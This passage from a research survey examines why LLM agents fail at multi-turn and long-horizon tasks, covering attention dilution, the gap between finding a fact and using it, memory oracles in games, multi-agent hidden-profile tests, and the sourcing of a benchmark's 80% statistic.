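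When the histories were correct, large models from 2025 almost always found the right number at turn 100, even though the list of numbers was in the first message, 99 turns earlier. The lookup was easy because each request contained the exact word that stood next to the number. A request such as "Book me a room for one night" contains no such cue for a date. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models lose facts merely because many turns have passed.

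By contrast, Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which reason before answering, had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read the reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to the old answers. Most leading models now reason before answering, so this simple kind of self-conditioning may have become less of a problem.

Reasoning models are not immune to their own errors. In the original sharding experiment, the performance of o3 and DeepSeek-R1 dropped as much as that of the other models. A model can safely ignore a wrong total because it doesn't affect the next number to add. It is more likely to keep the answer "three hours", which was sensible given what the user had said at the time.

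Sinha and colleagues also read annotated records of failed agent runs and estimated that something like self-conditioning was involved in 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. These estimates are rough, because an agent that repeats a failed search may be copying its own mistake or may just not know what else to try.

### Position and attention dilution

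The best-known claim about position comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu and colleagues, 2024). As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes it, models reliably retrieve information from the beginning or end of a long text but often ignore what is in the middle. The guide attributes this partly to attention dilution, which many papers give as the reason long inputs are hard.

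Attention is the operation by which a model looks back over its text. For each new token, an attention head gives every earlier token $j$ a score $z_j$ and converts the scores into shares that add up to one:

$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The shares determine how much each earlier token contributes to what the head passes on. Suppose that the score of the token with the travel date is higher than the scores of $n$ other tokens by a margin $\Delta$. Its share is then

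$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+n\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

With a margin of 5, the date gets 60% of the attention among 100 other tokens, 13% among 1,000 and 1.5% among 10,000. To get 60% among 10,000 tokens, it would need a margin of about 9.6. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the margin must grow with the logarithm of the text's length to guarantee a fixed share of attention. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) considers multiplying all attention scores by a factor proportional to this logarithm, so that the margin widens as the text grows.

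Measurements show that dilution occurs in practice. *LaPA²* (2025) tracked the attention models pay to a fixed opening passage while they write a long text, and found that it falls roughly in proportion to the total length. Many attention heads also put a large share of their attention on the first few tokens, regardless of content, because the shares must add up to 100%. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that this fixed loss does more harm in longer texts, where the remaining attention is split across more tokens. In *FocuSFT* (2026), a model with standard fine-tuning gave only 13.5% of its attention to the actual content of a 4,096-token agent conversation.

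But the formula contains the number of competing tokens, not the position of the target. The experiment proposed earlier places unrelated exchanges either before the date or after it. Both versions have the same number of tokens, so dilution alone predicts the same accuracy for both. Dilution alone also can't produce a U-shaped curve.

Dilution can still look like an effect of distance, because by the time a fact is four turns back in a real conversation, the transcript has also grown by four turns. If the model gives recent tokens higher scores, an old fact also has a smaller margin, and lowering the margin by 2 reduces attention to the fact about as much as multiplying the number of competitors by seven. A second date in the conversation can do more harm than thousands of irrelevant words, because two dates with the same score split the attention evenly however short the text is.

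Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of length by planting a one-line bug in a code base and showing the model between 5 and 10,000 lines around it. They also hid one faulty entry in a log of 25 to 500 bank transactions. In both tests, Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters became much less accurate as the text grew, and reasoning before answering helped less and less. But more code also means more lines that look suspicious, so the search would get harder even for a reader with perfect attention.

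Dilution is unlikely to be the main problem in a short tool-use dialogue. Restoring the old tool calls in C³-Bench raised scores even though it added competing tokens. Attention shares are also an uncertain guide to what a model uses, because a model has many heads and a single head that finds the date may be enough. Li and colleagues found that the attention Qwen3-14B gave to an old reply didn't distinguish the edits that helped from those that changed nothing.

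### Finding a fact and using it

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether a model that can find a fact can also use it, as it should if attention were the only problem. They split short problems into the facts and the question and put filler between them. They asked the model to solve each problem and, in a separate run, to recite the facts and the question word for word.

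When filler brought multiple-choice problems to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 problems without error, but its accuracy at answering them was 24.2% lower than without filler. In another example, with 25,000 spaces in the middle, a model copied out that x1 is 100 and that x2 equals x1, and concluded that x2 is 100. Three lines later, it wrote that it didn't have the value of x2.

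That model had clearly found the fact and then failed to use it. The overall figures are less conclusive because recitation was a separate request, and a model may find a fact when told to recite it but not look for it while solving a problem.

Du and colleagues then removed possible causes in turn. Llama and Mistral 7B still performed at least 7% worse on every task at 30,000 tokens when the filler was blank spaces instead of essays. When the spaces came first and the facts directly before the question, the losses reached 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. Greater total length can therefore reduce performance even when the distance between fact and question doesn't change.

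In the last version, they masked the filler so that the models couldn't attend to it. The models then attended to the same text as in the short problem, but with a gap in the position numbers. Masked tokens take no share of attention, so this rules out dilution. The table shows how many points each model lost compared with no gap.

| Task | Llama, gap of 3,750 tokens | Llama, 30,000 | Mistral, 3,750 | Mistral, 30,000 |
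|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 of 50 listed numbers | 11.0 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 34.0 |
| School math | 1.7 | 19.6 | 2.1 | 15.1 |
| Multiple choice | 11.3 | 21.1 | 4.7 | 11.8 |
| Writing Python functions | 5.5 | 50.0 | 7.3 | 7.9 |

This result comes closest to isolating the effect of distance in tokens, and the effect is large. Du and colleagues link it to a bias towards certain positions, which earlier work traces to training. If that is right, better training should reduce the effect.

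The effect is also much weaker in larger models. With 30,000 spaces between the facts and the question, GPT-4o made no mistakes in the adding task and lost 7.0 points in school math, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2. Du and colleagues couldn't run the masked version on these models because they are not open, and all five models they tested are now old. Even the smallest gap in the table, 3,750 tokens, is longer than a few brief exchanges about a trip.

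### Information that is encoded but doesn't guide the action

Du and colleagues inferred from what models wrote that there is a gap between finding information and using it. Luo and colleagues measured a similar gap inside the model. In the grid world, their readouts of the agent's activations often identified the best move while the agent chose a worse one.

The grid experiment does not test whether the agent can recover obstacles from distant turns, however, because the program keeps a map of all the squares seen so far and prints it in every prompt. The agent's mistakes come from how it uses information in the current prompt.

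Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in the mock store WebShop, where the agent does work from its instruction, its past actions and the current page. They compared pairs of products the agent could click on, counting as better the one that led to a higher reward when the model continued from there 40 times. In 40% to 44% of cases, the readout picked the better product and the agent preferred the worse one. The opposite happened in 8% to 13%.

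They also tested whether the model can use what the readout finds, by trying to change the agents' choices. Pushing the activations in the direction the readout relies on had little consistent effect. They then learned from examples how the activations change when one option becomes better than another, and added that change to the activations to favor the option the readout ranked highest. On 100 new grid maps, the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 14% to 30%, and that of Qwen2.5-32B from 59% to 68%. In WebShop, the larger model's average reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452 on a scale from 0 to 1.

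The agents' choices therefore respond to this kind of information if it reaches the right place in the right form. Some gains are small enough to be due to chance, such as GPT-OSS-20B's rise from 58% to 64% on the grid. The controller also replaced moves into known obstacles with the best valid move, which may explain part of the improvement on the grid.

Li and colleagues looked for internal signs of harmful replies in Qwen3-14B. Edits that improved the outcome changed the activations at later user messages slightly more than edits that made no difference. None of their measures worked consistently across the three kinds of task they examined.

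None of these studies examined a model's internal state when an agent booked the wrong night. A readout trained to recover the check-in date from that state could show whether the model still represented "14 March" when it filled in the tool call. If it did, better recall wouldn't fix the error.

### What can go wrong when the history is correct

C³-Bench supplies a correct history, so neither self-conditioning on errors nor invented details carried over from earlier turns can cause its long-range gap. These problems can add only to the failures of agents that work from their own transcripts.

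Dilution, gaps in position, competing values and the failure to use encoded information can occur without any errors. The last two seem more likely to matter in short dialogues, because experiments on length show clear effects mostly over thousands of tokens and in small models.

Correct replies can also mislead a model, even when the history is supplied. For example, the setting that made the t-SNE code wrong was correct for UMAP.

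The experiment by Li and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much of the sharding loss depends on the model's own errors. Their edited conversations contain all the user's messages with only "Acknowledged" in between. This is almost the same text as in the concatenated condition of the original experiment, where models kept 95% of their full score. In the edited conversations, the five models scored 57.7, or 78% of the roughly 74 they scored with full instructions. They kept 75% when their own replies were left in place.

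Spreading the facts over separate messages appears to do far more harm than anything the model writes between them. However, the comparison mixes two studies that used different models, and the strange string of neutral acknowledgments may itself do damage. The original replies also help in some conversations and hurt in others, so their net effect understates the harm they do. Testing the joined shards, the neutral replies and the original replies on the same models would resolve most of these uncertainties, and would need only one more condition than Li and colleagues already have.

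## Simulated worlds and team tasks where facts must be found

By the last turn of a sharded conversation, the user has stated every fact the model needs. An agent in a simulated world has to get the facts itself by asking questions, moving around or running experiments. It can therefore fail by never seeking a fact, as well as by forgetting one it found or combining remembered facts incorrectly. All three failures lower the final score, so to separate them, researchers do the finding, remembering or combining for the agent and measure how much its performance improves.

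### A hidden number from one to four

*Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a small game as an example. A program picks a number from 1 to 4. Once per turn, the agent can ask whether the number is odd, above 2, or equal to a specific number, such as 3. The agent submits an answer when it is ready.

Suppose the number is 3. The agent asks whether it is odd, and the answer "yes" rules out 2 and 4. It then asks whether the number is greater than 2, and "yes" rules out 1, so only 3 remains. Two questions are enough whatever the number is, because each answer removes half of the remaining possibilities.

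This is a simple case of the belief update, in which the answers are always right and each one just removes the states that contradict it. If $B$ is the set of states still possible and the program answers question $q$ with $a$, the new set is

$$B'=\{s\in B : \text{answer}(s,q)=a\}$$

"Is it 1?" is a worse opening question because three times out of four the answer is "no", which leaves three numbers. Going through the numbers one at a time takes 2.25 questions on average instead of 2. The difference grows as the numbers increase. Among 1,024 numbers, an agent that can choose the threshold in "Is it greater than…?" needs 10 questions, while going through them one at a time takes about 512 on average.

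The expected information from a yes-or-no question, in bits, depends only on the probability $p$ that the answer is "yes":

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At the start, "Is it odd?" gives 1 bit of information on average, and "Is it 1?" gives 0.81. Once the agent knows the number is odd, "Is it 2?" gives none, but "Is it 3?" gives 1 bit. Choosing useful questions therefore depends on remembering and combining the earlier answers.

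An agent that learns only that the number is odd and submits 1 has stopped gathering information too early. If it instead asks both good questions but submits 4, it has either lost track of the first answer or failed to combine the two, and the transcript looks the same either way.

### Games that reveal only their rules

The full test has 474 such games, each with five levels of difficulty, which makes 2,370 instances. The hidden object is a set, a sequence, a tree or a graph. The agent gets only the rules and succeeds if it submits the right answer within a limited number of turns.

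| Model | Success (%) | Average turns in solved games |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2 | 6.8 |
| Claude 4.5 | 73.6 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 45.5 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.1 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.7 | 10.1 |

The turn counts leave out failed games, so a model that solves only the easier games can look efficient. The success rates are middling partly because Fan and colleagues dropped games that earlier models solved more than 90% or less than 10% of the time. No scores seem to be available yet for the leading companies' late-2026 models on this test or similar ones, so it would be wrong to call any of these tests unsolved.

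Fan and colleagues tested whether poor questions were the problem by giving four models the answers to every possible question at the start. GPT-5.4 rose from 49.2% to 54.8% and Qwen3-Max from 43.7% to 46.3%, while DeepSeek 3.2 fell from 45.5% to 42.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 74.2% to 70.8%. If the models had failed mainly because they asked the wrong questions, their scores should have risen sharply. They seem to have failed more often because they could not combine the answers.

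The comparison is imperfect because a full set of answers can be long and mostly redundant, and playing turn by turn gives a model a chance to reason after each answer. Some failures also had nothing to do with reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 316 games, about half of its failures, because it sent a message in the wrong format. GPT-5.4 lost 122 games this way, about a tenth of its failures. GPT-5.4 almost never ran out of turns, so in most of its failures it submitted a wrong answer when it could still have asked more.

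Two variations test memory. In one, the program put the whole transcript of a different game before the new one. None of the four models did worse, which fits the evidence that extra text alone does little harm at moderate lengths. In the other, the program answered the agent's second question wrongly and corrected the answer on the next turn. This lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 16.7 points, GPT-5.4's by 12.5, Qwen3-Max's by 7.7 and DeepSeek 3.2's by 5.3. One outdated answer therefore did more harm than the irrelevant transcript, much as replaced values did in Wang and Sun's stream of updates.

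Fan and colleagues also asked the models which answers they could do without. In the number game, a "yes" to "Is it 3?" is sufficient alone, so an ideal player could discard the other five answers. The models discarded between 62% and 83% of the answers, and when they tried to solve the games with the rest, their scores fell by 13 to 24 points. An agent that summarizes its own history may likewise discard facts it still needs.

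### Hidden rules over hundreds of tool calls

The games above take about ten turns. For *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built three worlds in which an agent may make hundreds of tool calls. In the first, the agent moves around a ten-by-ten board with five letters on it, and each letter affects its score or energy according to a hidden rule. For example, an agent that steps on an A gains two points if the number of steps taken so far is divisible by three and loses one point otherwise. In the second world, the hidden rules transform sequences of letters. In the third, they are the laws of inheritance of an invented organism with three copies of each gene.

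The agent can restart the board, run Python code and keep notes. At the end, it describes the rules, and another language model, DeepSeek-R1, grades the description. The five models tested all date from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the models in two of the worlds, but human participants did better than any model.

Some agents stopped gathering evidence early. When the five models could choose when to finish, they averaged 18 to 25 tool calls in the letter-sequence world, compared with 54 to 99 when they had to complete a fixed number of experiments. Qwen3-235B lost 6.4 points there as a result. But more evidence is of little use to an agent that can't interpret it. In the genetics world, DeepSeek-V3 went from 71 calls to 12 and scored slightly higher.

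Luo, Zhang and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is the length of the task, not the difficulty of the individual rules. They base this on an experiment that tested GLM-4.5 on boards with one to five different letters. The last column below is a new calculation from their scores.

| Hidden rules | Share of rules found (%) | Rules found per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 0.28 |
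| 3 | 9.4 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 0.28 |

The share of rules found falls steeply because the total grows while the number found stays about the same. The percentages are exactly what 11 correct rules in 32 runs would give with a single rule, and 9 in 32 runs in each of the four conditions with more rules.

That isn't what one would expect if longer runs made the agent forget rules it had already found. Perhaps one rule was easy and the others were too hard, or the agent did only enough work to find one. The agent also failed in two thirds of the runs with a single rule, where it had no others to keep track of, so the difficulty of working out a rule seems to matter a great deal.

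Giving the agent more steps didn't reliably help either. GLM-4.5 scored 7.3 on the letter board with a limit of 125 steps and 6.6 with 150. The harness may be partly responsible, because it dropped the oldest messages once there were more than 200. If a tool call and its result count as two messages, the agent started to lose observations after about 100 calls, and it made between 182 and 352 calls at the highest step limits. It could recover the lost facts only from its notes. Clearing the transcript from time to time and having the agent reread its notes worked better, which supports this explanation.

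Luo, Zhang and colleagues propose a further cause, "in-context locking", in which an agent settles on an early assumption and stops testing alternatives. They found many examples by reading the transcripts, but their statistical evidence is weaker. The model's uncertainty about its next word fell during a run, which would also happen if the agent were learning the rules or writing in an increasingly regular format.

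### Many short turns or a few dense ones

An agent that finds facts may still have to pick them out of a huge log. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) creates such logs from a guessing game. A player tries to identify a hidden item, such as a Pokémon character. After each wrong guess, the player learns which attributes match and whether each number is too high or too low. The player can also use a search tool that lists the items with given attributes.

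A simple program plays the game, and the language model then answers questions about the log. The test measures how well the model remembers and combines facts from a log of 32,000 to 4 million tokens. It can't detect a failure to search for information, because the model doesn't choose any of the searches.

The logs come in two formats of about the same total length. In one, the tool returns only the items that fit all the requested attributes, so the replies are short and the game can run to hundreds of rounds. In the other, the tool returns a separate full list for each attribute, so there are fewer rounds with much more text in each. GPT-4.1 got these results with logs of 128,000 tokens:

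| Log format | Question is about | Tokens needed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few dense turns | Feedback on guesses | 536 | 68.2 |
| Many short turns | Feedback on guesses | 2,044 | 47.3 |
| Many short turns | Tool output | 3,041 | 36.0 |
| Few dense turns | Tool output | 11,440 | 25.3 |

"Tokens needed" is the amount of text a model has to go through to find and assemble the evidence for one question. Fang and colleagues call this adequate context length. To count how often a certain value appeared in the feedback, a model only has to read the feedback, which is short in a game with few rounds. To find duplicates in the tool output, it has to compare long lists, and the dense format makes those lists longer.

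Whether dense tool output or a large number of turns is harder depends on where the evidence is. Fang and colleagues conclude that dense output is a much greater challenge, and it does produce the lowest score in the table. But GPT-4.1 lost 20.9 points on questions about feedback when the format changed from few turns to many, and only 10.7 points on questions about the tool when it changed from short output to dense output.

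The amount of evidence predicts the order of all four scores, while total length barely varies and so can't predict it. But four scores is a small sample, and the two kinds of question may differ in difficulty for other reasons.

To answer the hardest questions, a model must identify the hidden item by combining clues from the whole log. GPT-4.1 got roughly 30% to 40% of these right in the shorter logs when the items were real Pokémon. When the researchers replaced every name and attribute with a code such as "Item_84", accuracy fell to nearly zero for almost all models. The clues were the same, so the earlier successes must have depended partly on what the models already knew about Pokémon.

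Length still mattered over larger ranges. GPT-4.1's average across the tasks fell below 30% at a million tokens, while Grok 4.1's stayed above 50% at two million.

### Separating forgetting from bad decisions

A bad move late in a game can come from forgetting or from poor judgment. *Beyond the Current Observation* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces RNG-Bench, a test designed to tell the two apart. In one of its two games, Matching Pairs, all the cards start face down and the agent turns over two at a time. If they match, they disappear; otherwise, they turn face down again. In the other game, the agent walks through a maze and sees only what is in front of it.

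Each model plays under two conditions. In the normal one, it has the current view and the transcript of what it has seen so far. In the other, a program adds the true hidden state to the prompt at every step, such as the positions of the cards or a map of the maze. If $S$ is the normal score and $S^*$ the score with this help, the memory gap is

$$\text{Memory gap}=\left(1-\frac{S}{S^*}\right)\times 100\%$$

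An agent that matches 40% of the pairs alone and 80% with help has a memory gap of 50%. If help raised its score only to 42%, the gap would be about 5%, and the main problem would be its choice of moves or its understanding of the rules.

The measured gaps were 46 to 51 points in Matching Pairs and 31 to 41 in the maze. Ding and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining errors come from forgetting.

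This is convincing for the cards, where each missing fact is a single picture in a single place, but less so for the maze. A map does more than remind the agent of what it saw, because it already combines dozens of separate views and shows how they fit together. The maze gap therefore includes failures to combine views as well as failures to remember them. Showing the agent its old views again, without a map, would separate the two. The true state may also correct pictures that the model misread, so some of the gap may come from misreading rather than forgetting.

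In single-player Matching Pairs with 100 cards, GPT-5.4 matched 62.3% of the pairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 50.0%. In a 13-by-13 maze, Gemini reached the goal in half of its attempts and GPT-5.4 in a fifth. Gemini also won all 16 of its head-to-head games of Matching Pairs against the other models, helped by cards that its opponents had turned over. The change in images may partly explain why this reverses the single-player order, since the head-to-head games used pictures of playing cards and the single-player boards used patterns of visual noise.

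Ding and colleagues' agents still had their observations in the transcript, whereas *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) uses Battleship to test what an agent does when its memory no longer contains the shots it has fired. The test counts how often the agent fires at the same square again, how often it admits that it can't tell where it has fired, and how many ships it hits. In one condition, with eight games each, Claude Opus averaged 0.375 hits per game (3 in total) and a Llama model averaged 2.6 (21 in total).

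The hit count doesn't prove that Llama handled the loss better. An agent that stops to report a missing record will get few hits, but a customer at risk of a double booking would want it to stop.

### Oracles for planning, state and history

Ding and colleagues supply only the hidden state. Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, use the same approach to compare three kinds of help, called oracles. The planning oracle suggests a small next task on the best route to the goal. The state oracle reports the current state of the world. The history oracle deletes the old transcript, which is possible only if the state oracle has already given the agent everything it needs.

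Their simplest world, ListWorld, shows why tracking the state is hard even when nothing is hidden. For example, an agent has to turn the list A, B, C, D, E into A, C, E by removing items by position, counting from zero. After it removes B at position 1, D moves from position 3 to position 2. An agent that still goes by the original list then removes the item at position 3, which is now E, and can't get E back.

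In TreeWorld, the agent searches a tree for a certain value and sees a branch only after opening it. GridWorld shows the whole map from the start and tests whether the agent can find its way around holes. Only TreeWorld has facts the agent must seek, but all three require the agent to track what its own actions have changed.

Rakhsha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. No single kind of help was best everywhere:

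- In ListWorld, deleting the history helped most.
- In TreeWorld, reporting the state helped most, probably because the agent otherwise has to remember which branches it hasn't opened yet.
- In GridWorld, planning helped, reporting the state made little difference and deleting the history did harm.

Gemma 3 models gained very little from planning help in ListWorld, although the paper's abstract describes such help as consistently useful. It is easy to see that D must be removed but harder to know where D is now.

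The effect of deleting the history also depended on model size. For a fair comparison, the researchers gave larger models longer tasks so that all models started from about the same success rate. Deleting the history helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but hurt those with 14 and 32 billion. The larger models gained more from the report of the current state. In ListWorld, GPT-4o also seemed to do worse without its history. Long transcripts may therefore hurt small models but help large ones, which matches the experiments on text length, where small models had the clearest losses.

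The agent also had to be very consistent to succeed. In some settings, more than 60% of its individual steps were among the best available, but it almost never completed the task. Errors add up over many steps, and in ListWorld the agent can't undo them.

An oracle can also make a skill look unimportant, because an agent that needs both a plan and knowledge of where it is may gain nothing from being given only one of them. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore also tested combinations of oracles. They ran the models with extended thinking turned off, so the results may not hold for models that reason at length before each step.

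### When looking costs something

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, February 2026) tests an agent that sees a five-by-five section of a larger grid and has to collect three keys and leave through a door. The agent can look further or reveal unknown squares, but doing either uses energy. Some squares follow hidden rules, and conditions change during the game.

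GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 48% to 50% of the games on the smallest grid and 26% to 38% on the largest. Chance could easily produce the changes in model ranking between grid sizes that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka stress, because each score comes from 50 games and has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

The record of the agents' actions shows that the leading models did nearly all the looking that used energy in the first few steps, then mostly moved. Yet the conditions changed every 25 steps, and the game moved the agent to a different square every 50 steps. An agent that had understood this would probably have looked again after each change, unless it was short of energy.

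### Beliefs that don't reach the action

An agent can find the facts, remember them and combine them into a correct view of the situation, yet still act as if it hadn't. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied this in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, using Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss in games with incomplete information. They decoded the models' internal representations of the hidden state and compared them with what the models said.

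The internal representations were substantially more accurate than the models' own reports. Acting optimally on them would have raised the payoff in about 95% of the games. The readouts in the grid world and the mock store showed the same kind of gap, where models represented the better option but chose a worse one. Sobotka and colleagues also found the representations brittle, so they may not be reliable enough to build an agent on.

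Asking an agent what it believes can therefore underestimate what it has worked out. *Instrumenting Failure* (November 2026) tested Qwen, Mistral and OLMo models in similar games. It scored their stated beliefs on a scale where 0 means giving every possibility the same probability and 1 means giving the correct probabilities. The best result was 0.29, and the models did worse than a player who never changes its mind. These scores suggest a severe failure to combine evidence, but part of the problem may be that the models failed to report what they had worked out.

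### Teams that don't pool their facts

Sometimes the missing fact is in another agent's prompt. Companies increasingly split work among several agents, and each may see different documents or tool results. Psychologists have studied the same problem in human groups since the 1980s with a task called the hidden profile. Everyone in the group knows facts that point to a wrong choice, and each member also has private facts that point to the right one when combined with the other members' facts.

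Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) turned this into a test called HiddenBench in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one of its tasks, four agents must choose where people should go to escape a disaster. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies and lies across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes North Hill look like the worst choice.

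Each agent also has one private fact. The river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a large fire has stopped the truck. The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the other two rule out the tunnel. North Hill still has a driveway, so it is the right answer. No agent can work this out alone, and none knows that the others have different information.

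Li, Naito and Shirado tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta on HiddenBench, which has 65 tasks. A single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. When the facts were divided among several agents, they were right 30.1% of the time after discussion. The shared facts in these tasks lead agents away from the right answer, and random guessing among three destinations would do slightly better than the divided agents did.

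Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 67.1% after discussion and about 98% when given all the facts. At the other extreme, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower after discussion than when given all the facts. Models that solved the tasks well alone did not always do well in a group.

The selection of tasks helps explain the high single-agent score. GPT-4.1 generated most of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those it solved at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% with only its own share. But they didn't select tasks by how well a discussion went, so the poor results after discussion are not a result of the selection.

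People find such tasks hard too. On three of them, human groups scored 12.5% before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, while people who had all the facts scored 60.4%. GPT-4.1 scored 0.8% before discussion and 23.3% afterwards, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between the initial score and the score with all the facts for people, and 31% for GPT-4.1.

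### What forced disclosure changes

Li, Naito and Shirado then changed the rules of the discussion for GPT-4.1 on the same three tasks.

| Condition | Correct after discussion (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 23.3 |
| Extra agent summarizes what the others have said | 10.0 |
| Agents know that their information may differ | 36.7 |
| Agents have instructions to share everything | 46.7 |
| One of the four agents argues against the others | 49.2 |
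| Every agent reveals all its facts first | 96.7 |

When the agents had all the facts, they almost always chose correctly, so they were able to combine them. The summaries didn't help, which suggests that the agents hadn't forgotten what the others said. They failed because the agents with private facts didn't offer them and the others didn't ask, so the summaries couldn't include those facts.

Li, Naito and Shirado interpret the 46.7% as evidence that disclosure alone isn't enough, but their 96.7% result is evidence against that. More likely, agents told to share everything still left things out.

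These comparisons are based on only three tasks and one model from 2025. The evidence that larger groups do worse is also limited. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, but groups of seven had only five tasks, and groups of six improved more than groups of five.

If all the agents belong to one system, an engineer can often avoid the problem by having the harness copy each agent's facts to all the others. This works with four short facts but is less practical when each agent has read thousands of pages and doesn't know which detail the others lack. The ICML 2026 version of the paper reports that a simple structure, in which agents bring up new facts and challenge the leading answer, closes much of the gap.

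### Why win rates mislead

The agents in HiddenBench share a goal, but in the party game Werewolf, some players lie. Three of the nine players are secretly werewolves and kill someone each night, and during the day all the players discuss whom to vote out. Among the werewolves' opponents, the seer can check one player's role each night, and the witch has a poison that kills a chosen player.

Each side's win rate, though the obvious score, is a poor measure of any single decision. A player may vote for a werewolf and still lose because the others didn't, or poison a teammate and still win because the werewolves made a worse mistake.

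Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, recorded 1,080 games to examine how the results came about. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat played every role. A separate program estimated how likely each player was to be a werewolf, using only what the agent in question was allowed to know.

Showing these estimates to all the agents raised the good side's win rate from 20.5% to 39.0% over 200 matched pairs of games, which is too large a difference to be chance. It would be natural to conclude that the good players used the estimates to find the werewolves. Three of the audit's other results make this doubtful:

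- The agents' choices matched the program's top suspect only 21% of the time.
- When only the good players saw the estimates, their side won 25.3% of the games. When only the werewolves saw them, the good side won 31.3%.
- The program's top suspect was a werewolf 68.6% of the time overall, but this includes the werewolves' own estimates, and they know who their partners are. With estimates for the good side only, it was right 49.3% of the time, when picking at random would be right about 37.5% of the time.

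The second result, that help for the werewolves seems to have benefited their opponents more, sounds paradoxical but may be due to chance. With 150 games in each group, a gap of six points has a margin of error of about ten points.

Win rates can also vary between runs with the same agents. When Gao and colleagues repeated the version with estimates for everyone, with more games running at the same time, the good side won 30.0% of 100 games, down from 39.0% in the first run. Neither run had any technical errors from the model. If the prompt had also changed between the runs, a researcher might have attributed the drop to the new prompt.

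The effect was clearer in individual decisions. Without the estimates, the witch used the poison in 29 of 200 games and poisoned a good player 22 times. With them, the witch used it in 11 games and poisoned a good player 4 times. The witch poisoned 7 werewolves in both cases. With the estimates, the witch was more careful about acting on a weak suspicion but no better at finding werewolves.

Avoiding wrong poisonings can't account for the whole effect. With the estimates, the good side won 37 more games and made 18 fewer wrong poisonings. Even if each avoided mistake had turned a loss into a win, 19 of the extra wins would remain unexplained.

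## Evidence from real users and deployed agents

The practical importance of the low scores on C³-Bench and WildToolBench depends on how often real requests rely on something said earlier, and on how much it affects users when an agent mishandles those requests.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

C³-Bench and WildToolBench both cite a figure of 80% to justify their design. C³-Bench states that in a series of tasks "80% users modify or expand previous tasks, often omitting previous information". WildToolBench states that 80% of users ask follow-up questions and "may modify or omit contextual information". Neither sentence gives the rate at which users omit information.

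Both papers cite *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Modelling with Utterance ReWriter* (Su, Shen and colleagues, 2019), which examined 2,000 conversations from Chinese social media. Of the messages, 52.4% omitted something, 33.5% contained a reference such as a pronoun, and 29.7% did neither. These figures imply that about 16% did both.

These are shares of messages, not of users. The conversations are also social media chat from 2019, not requests to an agent. Chinese lets speakers drop pronouns, as Su and colleagues note, so the rate could well be lower in English. The conversations their annotators later rewrote had three messages each, so any missing detail was at most two messages back. The study therefore can't show how often people rely on something they said much earlier, which is when models do worst.

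The 80% in the paper refers to something else. A chatbot has about 80% less text to read when it gets only the last message, rewritten to make sense alone, instead of the whole conversation. Perhaps someone copied the wrong number. *Robust Dialogue Utterance Rewriting as Sequence Tagging* (2020) correctly cites the same study for "more than 70% of the utterances".

The benchmarks' other evidence is weaker. C³-Bench cites ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, and WildToolBench cites the announcement of Vicuna, a chatbot trained on such conversations. Yu and colleagues add that the 80% matches their observations from "a large collection of real user logs", but they give no sample size or count. Modeling the test's requests on these logs should make the wording realistic, but it doesn't show how common such requests are. Long-range items make up 23% of the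 follow-up tasks in C³-Bench, and nobody seems to have measured the share of such requests in real use.

Su and colleagues also offer early evidence that chatbots perform worse when users leave out what they said earlier. After asking about the weather in Beijing, a user of their task chatbot asked what clothes would be suitable, and the chatbot took this for a shopping request. When a second program first rewrote each message as a complete sentence, the chatbot's precision in recognizing what users wanted rose from 80.8% to 89.9%. In a month-long trial with users of a social chatbot, the same change lengthened the average conversation from 6.3 to 7.7 turns. But the part of the social chatbot that received the rewritten messages read only one message at a time, so the trial shows the effect of having no history. A modern agent usually has the history and fails to use it.

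### Requests that are vague from the start

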